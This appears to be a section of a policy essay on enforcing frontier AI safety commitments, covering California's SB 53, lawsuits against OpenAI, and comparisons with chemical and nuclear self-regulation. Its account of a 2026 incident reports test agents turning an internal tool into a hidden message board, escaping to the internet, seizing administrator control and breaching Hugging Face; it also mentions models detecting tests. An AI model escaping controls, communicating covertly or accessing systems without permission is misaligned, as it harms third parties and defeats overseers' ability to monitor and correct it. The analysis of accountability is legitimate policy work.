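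A promise can also become binding when an official demands it in return for something. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed the 2025 agreement covering OpenAI's safety committee when he cleared the company's restructuring, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter summarising a POLITICO report. OpenAI can't remove a commitment from that agreement by posting a new version on its website.

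### How the Hugging Face attack reached the courts

The most important legal test so far concerns the attack of July 2026. OpenAI had been measuring how well an unreleased model could hack, with the filters that normally block such activity switched off. The model's agents were supposed to have no internet access except through an internal copy of Artifactory, a tool for storing software. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) sets out the sequence alleged in a later lawsuit, which draws heavily on an August technical report by OpenAI and a separate report by METR:

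- By 26 May, agents had turned Artifactory into a hidden message board and used a flaw in it to reach the internet.
- On 26 June, they took administrator control of it.
- On 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised tool offline. It resumed the tests two days later, and the agents soon built a new message board.
- On 10 and 11 July, they used leaked credentials to request private datasets from Hugging Face, then uploaded a malicious dataset that made its servers reveal confidential information. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one small part of the system to controlling several clusters of machines.

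According to the lawsuit, about 1,200 agents used the hidden channel and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI learned of it days later from Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, compared the detailed account that Hugging Face published that month with OpenAI's much shorter one.

SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, so it can easily exclude near misses. A catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 people or a billion dollars' worth of property. The definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The hidden message board might qualify, but OpenAI could reasonably argue that it did not.

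#### A non-profit sues

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. It sued in its own name, not on behalf of a class of victims, and is not asking for damages. Its argument has four steps:

1. California's computer crime law forbids knowingly accessing a computer system without permission, or causing somebody or something else to do so.
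2. OpenAI's agents did this to Hugging Face. Under a state law in force since January, OpenAI can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.
3. California's Unfair Competition Law lets a private party sue over a breach of another law if it suffered a loss of its own. LASST says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing officials and the public on the attack.
4. The court should therefore forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing systems without authorisation, whether directly or through its agents.

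The third step has some legal support, because California's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that diverted staff time can be enough of a loss. The word "knowingly" may be a bigger obstacle. OpenAI can't blame the agents' autonomy, but it can still argue that it did not know what they were doing. So what its staff had noticed by 5 July, when they took Artifactory offline, could matter a great deal.

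OpenAI called the attack a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit". LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not. Victims may have commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a large AI company, so a law may go unenforced if only victims can enforce it.

#### California sues

State officials were also investigating. Alabama announced a subpoena, a legal demand for information, in August (Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)). California issued its own in September, which California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes as part of a formal investigation of the attack.

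California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The cover of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, but not SB 53.

The unfair competition claim comes closest to enforcing a voluntary promise. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI then removed safeguards, missed signs that agents had escaped and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If the state proves this, OpenAI will have misled the public with its safety claims, whether or not any statute required it to make them. The nuisance claim requires the state to show that OpenAI's testing unreasonably endangers the public. The court could then order the company to remove the danger.

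California is seeking an order to stop the harm, $2,500 for each violation of the competition law and any profits from the conduct (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer faces. Other developers have reported similar incidents, which may justify suing them too, but that doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its own testing.

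During the investigation, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. But the state accuses the company of obstruction. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", other public material and redacted copies of messages. If the state's account is accurate, a court may have to enforce a subpoena before a reluctant company answers in full.

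#### Allegations, investigations and rulings

The table shows the stage that each matter had reached by early December 2026.

| Matter | Stage | Is a broken safety promise at issue? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex under SB 53 | Allegation by the Midas Project; no public case by the state | Yes |
| FTC inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and others | Investigation | Not known; it concerns possible harm to consumers |
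| Alabama and OpenAI | Investigation | Not known; it concerns oversight and safeguards |
| Florida v. OpenAI and Sam Altman | Lawsuit; the state has requested a temporary injunction | Mostly harm to ChatGPT's users |
| LASST v. OpenAI | Lawsuit | No; it concerns hacking |
| California v. OpenAI | Lawsuit | Partly |
| European Commission, Anthropic and OpenAI | Investigations reportedly planned | Not known |

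No court or regulator is known to have ruled on whether a company broke the law in any of these matters. The oldest lawsuit in the table is Florida's, from 1 June. PPC Land (2026) reports that it contains ten claims and that the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General also wants Altman held personally liable. In September, the state asked the court to block OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight, a restriction that would go well beyond anything in OpenAI's own framework.

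No known penalty has been imposed under SB 53 either, though the law is less than a year old. Bonta said in September that the state was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*). The choice of laws in the November complaint may reflect that attack more than doubt about SB 53. A claim under the Unfair Competition Law can also rest on a breach of another statute.

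### Would a $1 million fine deter anyone?

In the simplest model of deterrence, a company breaks a rule if it expects to gain more than it expects to pay:

> A fine deters a breach only if: probability of a fine × size of the fine > gain from the breach

Suppose Larkfield could earn an extra $20 million by skipping a promised test and releasing its model two weeks early. SB 53's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, so Larkfield would profit from the breach even if it were certain to be fined. If it had only a 10% chance of paying the maximum fine, its expected penalty would be $100,000, and the fine would have to exceed $200 million to deter it.

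The same fine could deter smaller breaches. If Larkfield would save only $50,000 by not writing a quarterly summary, a more than 5% chance of being fined would be enough to deter it. SB 53 may therefore be better at getting companies to file documents than at making them delay a valuable model.

Gallagher argues that a $1 million fine does little to deter a company like OpenAI, which was valued at $730 billion. This is probably true for major releases, but the fine should be compared with what the company gains from the breach rather than with its valuation, because even a rich company has no reason to pay $1 million to save $50,000.

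The calculation is different under other laws. If Larkfield's worldwide turnover is $10 billion, the maximum European fine is about $300 million. A 10% chance of paying it has an expected cost of $30 million, which is more than the $20 million gain. If a California court could take away the $20 million as well as imposing a $1 million fine, Larkfield would pay $21 million if caught. The breach would still be profitable on average unless the chance of being caught were above about 95% (20 ÷ 21).

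The total penalty also depends on how violations are counted. At $2,500 each, 80 incidents would cost $200,000, while a misleading statement counted once for each of a million customers would cost $2.5 billion. A court would have to decide which way of counting was fair.

The law is a stronger constraint than the formula implies, because the formula leaves out other reasons to comply. A lawsuit costs money even if the company wins, and it can make embarrassing emails public. An injunction might delay the next model by months, which could hurt the company far more than the fine. Executives may fear for their own reputations, and many employees will follow a legal rule simply because it is the law.

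Other omissions have the opposite effect. Larkfield can lower the probability of punishment by publishing less or by writing a framework too vague to break. It also gains immediately, while a fine may come years later. The formula compares the fine only with Larkfield's gain. If the untested model helped someone kill thousands of people, a penalty just above $20 million would not reflect the harm.

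### Should the law set minimum standards?

Dean Ball, a policy analyst and former White House adviser, has defended SB 53's flexibility. In Gallagher's summary, Ball argues that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should lead. The frameworks' history gives this some support. Anthropic stopped treating quick biology tests as proof of safety once its models could pass most of them. If a legislature had written those tests into law in 2023, it might still be debating how to replace them.

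Gallagher accepts that politicians shouldn't write technical standards but objects to leaving the job to the companies. SB 53 and similar laws do little to stop a company from weakening its promises when they become inconvenient, and no independent body has to check whether the company kept them.

Accounting regulation in the United States takes a middle course, in which a private board of experts writes the rules for public companies and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI. The government would decide what outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. These bodies could update their methods faster than a legislature could update the law, but they might compete by being lenient, so the government would need enough expertise to notice.

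Stricter rules would probably face challenges in court. xAI has sued to block another California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Sokhansanj explains that xAI considers this requirement forced speech and a taking of its trade secrets, both barred by the U.S. Constitution, and that others could use the same arguments against future transparency laws. Congress could also override state laws like SB 53. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but it did not propose federal requirements for safety frameworks.

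Lawmakers can set some minimum standards without predicting how the technology will develop. A law could require companies to list every material change, keep old versions online and publish a weaker rule some weeks before relying on it. Larkfield could still raise its limit from two to six, but outsiders would have time to object before the release. These requirements wouldn't guarantee a safe limit, because they wouldn't give anyone outside Larkfield the power to reject it.

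### How the law does on the three-part test

Legal pressure has made companies answer more than they otherwise might. Anthropic published a compliance framework because of SB 53, and OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control in response to California's investigation. The answers are incomplete, according to the state, but OpenAI can't ignore a lawsuit the way it could ignore a campaign group.

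The law has changed some paperwork, but there is little evidence so far that it has changed how companies build or release models. OpenAI tightened its controls in August, before either lawsuit over the attack was filed. It may have expected legal trouble, but the attack alone was enough reason to tighten them.

OpenAI has to pay lawyers and spend time on these cases, so the law has already imposed a burden on it. No company is known to have paid a fine or damages, or come under a court order, for breaking a frontier safety promise. The pending cases could change that, and courts and regulators can impose these consequences even on a company that does not care about its critics or customers. For now, a company can avoid much of the risk under SB 53 by promising less.

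## Can answerability work without penalties?

If only penalties make companies behave, frontier safety promises have probably done little good so far. Companies in other industries have also been asked to explain themselves without facing penalties, in some cases for more than 30 years, and the results are mixed.

### How explaining could help

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes three ways a trade association can influence its members without formal penalties. Members can copy one another's good practices, come to share new values, and embarrass those who fall behind. Copying needs the least pressure, because companies often adopt practices that save them money or trouble. If an AI company explains at an industry meeting how it caught a model escaping from a test environment, its rivals have good reason to adopt the same method.

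A public promise also changes what people inside a company can expect of each other, even if none of them believes a court would enforce it. An engineer at Larkfield who wants to delay a release can point to the promise, and a manager who wants to go ahead has to explain why it doesn't apply.

Fear of punishment can also keep people quiet. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the American government's inquiry into the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes a survey of the rig's crew a few weeks before the explosion. About 46% of respondents thought some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. Those workers feared their bosses rather than a regulator, but a company that expects a fine has a similar reason to say less. Under that threat, a cautious lawyer might delete a statement like Anthropic's admission that it could barely rule out a dangerous capability.

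Voluntary rules can also become drafts for law, as safety frameworks have in California. The American oil industry's main lobby group wrote a safety standard for offshore work in 1993, and the federal government included it in its workplace safety rules in October 2010. That gave the industry 17 years to try it out, but the government acted only after the Deepwater Horizon explosion had killed 11 people.

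### How it could fail

A company that answers voluntarily can choose its audience. Larkfield's chief executive might spend three hours with a friendly podcaster and decline an invitation from a parliamentary committee. The public would then hear the company explain itself at length without facing many difficult questions.

Weak performers may also join a voluntary scheme to hide their poor performance, which King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". Once every company has signed the same code, outsiders find it harder to tell which ones are careful. After an accident, a careless company can point to its membership as evidence that it took safety seriously.

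Competition makes this worse. Suppose ten AI companies share a reputation. Meeting a safety standard costs each company $10 million, and each company that meets it raises public trust, which is worth $3 million to each of the ten.

| Who meets the standard? | Larkfield's gain |
|---|---|
| All ten companies | 10 × $3 million − $10 million = $20 million |
| Everyone except Larkfield | 9 × $3 million = $27 million |
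| Nobody | $0 |

Larkfield is $7 million better off if it leaves the work to the others. If all the companies reason this way, they all end up with nothing. A penalty of more than $7 million would solve the problem, but so would the loss of anything else worth that much to Larkfield, such as cheap insurance or its rivals' cooperation. A very large company might meet the standard anyway, if the industry's reputation were worth more than $10 million to it alone. The Australian Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution* suggests that most firms' voluntary compliance may ultimately depend on somebody coercing the few that would otherwise free-ride.

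Some voluntary schemes have failed badly. In 2004, the Securities and Exchange Commission let large American investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The commission's chairman ended the programme in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed". Also in 2008, a dam in Tennessee released more than a billion gallons of coal ash, a waste that electric utilities had been managing under a voluntary plan instead of federal rules. Two conspicuous failures don't show how often such schemes fail.

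### Did the public agree to any of this?

Rost (2026) objects in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that the people a dangerous model could harm had no part in deciding how much danger was acceptable. This objection would remain even if every company kept its commitments.

Rost rated six ways of governing AI or other dangerous technology, including the EU's AI Act and international nuclear inspections, against six requirements from political theory. The voluntary commitments of frontier AI companies did worst, failing on four:

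- Legitimacy: the people bound by a decision should get reasons that they could reasonably accept. AI companies define the risks, choose the tests and interpret the results themselves.
- Accountability, in roughly Bovens's sense.
- Non-domination: people affected by a decision should be able to challenge it and have it reviewed or overridden.
- Resilience: if a company's own safety team fails or leaves, something else should take over.

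Rost alone made these ratings and presents the patterns in them as hypotheses for others to test. The accountability rating seems too harsh. Rost writes that companies report on themselves with no outside verification, but METR has read Anthropic's private evidence and published criticism of it.

The rating for legitimacy is harder to dispute. The public did not choose METR, and METR does not represent the public. Penalties would not fix this. If California fined Larkfield for exceeding the limit it had set on how much its models can help with biological attacks, the public would still have had no say in that limit. A limit set by a legislature after an open debate, with no fine attached, would be more legitimate but might achieve less.

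### Responsible Care had fewer accidents but no less pollution

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster hurt public opinion of the whole American chemical industry, and in 1989 its main trade association created a program called Responsible Care. Members had to accept ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. They assessed their own progress each year and sent the results, signed by the chief executive, to the association.

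The codes were about as close to a penalty-free regime as a large industry has come. They required companies to have certain procedures but set no limits on pollution. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. No outsider had to check the assessments. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for breaking the codes by the time King and Lenox studied it.

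King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that estimate.

Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members, as the argument about cover predicts. Members also improved more slowly than non-members, though this result lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. They found no sign that membership had helped.

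Comparing members with non-members is difficult because companies choose whether to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this partly by looking at a company's other plants. If local pressure forces a company to clean up its New Jersey plant, joining Responsible Care then costs the company less, but that pressure has no direct effect on its Louisiana plant. If the Louisiana plant's pollution changes after the company joins, membership is a more likely cause.

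They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent non-member plants. An earlier draft found no average difference in pollution per employee in most of its tests, so the figure depends a good deal on the method. None of this work found that membership reduced pollution.

The same researchers found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. A second method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

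The most likely explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own staff, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Companies had reason to use what they learned about preventing accidents, whether or not anyone punished them. If that is right, answerability without penalties works best for dangers that a company already wants to avoid.

#### Did outside checks help?

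Andrew King recalls in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the chemical industry's association at first resisted its critics' findings, but then changed the programme's leadership, brought in outside verification and created a system for disciplining members. King thought the changes had helped, citing evidence that members had become more likely to have systems for managing their environmental impact.

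Later studies that measured results were less encouraging. Outside certification became compulsory for members in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents.

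Certifiers may have confirmed that companies had the required procedures without asking whether those procedures reduced pollution. AI companies that hire auditors to check compliance with their own frameworks could face the same problem.

Responsible Care may have protected the chemical industry's reputation better than it protected the environment. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one firm's accident did less harm to other chemical firms after the industry set up its self-regulatory body.

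### Nuclear operators had a regulator behind them

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. They feared that another accident at any plant could ruin them all, hence the title of Rees's (1994) book about them, *Hostages of Each Other*. According to King and Lenox, Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing accident risk.

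*Changing Business as Usual* describes how INPO worked in about 2010. A team of around 20 people, many of them from other operators, inspected each site every two years. They spent two weeks preparing and two on site, then wrote a report that only INPO, the site's managers and the company's chief executive saw. INPO shared useful lessons with the other operators without naming the plant.

Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives in a private room and told them the grade of every site, from 1 (best) to 5. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. Executives of poorly rated plants usually described how they would fix the problems, and other companies might lend them staff.

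This is the strongest example of answerability in the four cases. The forum had expertise, full access and comparable grades, and the actor could not avoid its questions. Secrecy probably made people more candid, but it also kept families living beside a plant from learning its grade. INPO would also have a legitimacy problem by Rost's standard.

Operators did face penalties under INPO, however. Their insurer saw the grades and charged well-rated plants less. A company that left INPO would have had to arrange equivalent oversight or risk losing its insurance, and none had left. INPO also told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, about serious problems at particular plants.

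The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how these pressures worked together. From December 1984, INPO's expert peer inspectors reported widespread safety problems, including staff asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and held more inspections, but the company's response did not satisfy it. Years of explanation had not fixed the problems when the NRC ordered the plant to shut. When the company proposed a plan for reopening, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

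The industry's record improved, but nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, the rate of collective radiation accidents fell to about a sixth of its level in the 1980s. Every operator belonged to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC also introduced new requirements after Three Mile Island.

The regulator also uses voluntary promises. The NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) explains that in 2015, after the Fukushima disaster, the NRC decided not to make operators' guidelines for severe accidents compulsory. Instead, each operator committed in writing to keep its guidelines up to date, and the NRC checks them periodically. Although these commitments are voluntary, operators make them to a regulator that inspects their plants and controls their licences.

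### Publishing data and reviewing other governments

King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the United States has the Toxics Release Inventory. Since 1987, the law has required plants with at least ten full-time staff to report their emissions of listed chemicals each year if they handle more than a set amount of them. A plant can be fined for failing to report, but the inventory sets no limit on how much it may release.

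Total toxicity-weighted emissions from the chemical industry fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996. Publicity may have shamed companies into cutting them, but its effect is hard to separate from other causes, including new air pollution regulations. The inventory's clearest achievement was allowing two academics with no access to the companies to discover that Responsible Care's members were not outperforming non-members. The industry then had to respond to a measurement it did not control.

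Governments also answer to one another. Countries that join the 1997 anti-bribery convention of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, agree to let other members review how well they punish companies that bribe foreign officials. The OECD publishes the reviews but can't fine anyone. In 2006, Britain dropped an investigation into arms sales to Saudi Arabia by BAE Systems, a defence company. The reviewers criticised the decision and pressed Britain to replace its outdated bribery laws, and Parliament passed a new Bribery Act in 2010. The reviews may have helped bring about the Act, but Britain's own law reform commission had also recommended a new law, and American prosecutors were pursuing BAE.

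| Regime | Who received the account | What probably did the work | Penalty in the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, before certification | The trade association | Shared methods for preventing accidents | Expulsion, which nobody expected |
| INPO | Rival chief executives, and sometimes the regulator | Expert peers with comparable grades | Costlier insurance, dismissal, a shutdown |
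| Toxics Release Inventory | The public | Comparable data | Fines for not reporting |
| OECD reviews | Other governments and the public | Expert peers and publicity | None from the OECD, but foreign prosecutors could act |

### Would any of this work for frontier AI?

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the most attractive model because AI also has few companies. Twelve have frontier safety frameworks, while INPO has 22 members, so the chief executives could easily meet as a group. But nuclear operators sold electricity in markets where regulation limited competition, and they risked little by teaching each other. AI companies compete for the same customers and staff, and a visiting inspector from a rival could learn valuable secrets. The Deepwater Horizon inquiry raised the same concern about oil companies, which also worried that cooperating on safety might expose them to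 competition-law claims.

AI also changes faster than nuclear reactors do. An INPO team could return to the same reactor after two years and see whether the operator had fixed the problems it had found. A frontier model may be obsolete before a second inspection, so inspectors would have to focus on what lasts longer, such as how a company monitors its AI agents and who can stop a release.

INPO's greatest advantage was that the NRC could close a plant. No American regulator has comparable power over frontier models. The European Commission comes closer, so an AI version of INPO is more likely to be backed by a regulator in Europe.

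Responsible Care covered a large and fairly anonymous industry, where a small chemical firm could neglect the codes without any journalist noticing. Google or OpenAI would find that harder, so the program's poor results on pollution may be too pessimistic a guide to AI. The similarity in incentives is more worrying. AI companies have good commercial reasons to stop a model from deleting a customer's files, as chemical firms did to prevent explosions, but weaker reasons to spend heavily on preventing a catastrophe that would mostly harm strangers.

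An inventory for AI would need measures that stay the same across companies and over time. A pound of arsenic is the same in every plant and every year, but companies and evaluators dispute how to measure a dangerous ability. Tests can show that a model has such an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. Rost adds that models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. It would be easier to start with simpler facts, such as the date of each safety report, the number of times agents escaped their controls, and the computing power used for safety. Even these would need common definitions, because otherwise a company could report fewer escapes by defining the term more narrowly.

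The OECD's reviewers compare a country's laws and prosecutions with a treaty its government accepted. AI companies each write their own framework, so peer reviewers would have no shared standard to apply. Governments also tend to remain in the OECD for decades, while a company could leave a voluntary review at any time.

All these regimes could also learn from accidents. The nuclear industry reorganised after Three Mile Island, and the chemical industry did so after Bhopal, where thousands of people died. If an AI model helped to cause a far larger catastrophe, there might be no comparable chance to improve the rules afterwards.

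AI companies therefore need to learn from smaller failures. Nuclear operators can report minor events and broken equipment to a database that INPO shares with all its members and, to a limited extent, with the NRC. AI companies could report every case of an agent getting past its controls to a similar database, even when the agent does no damage.
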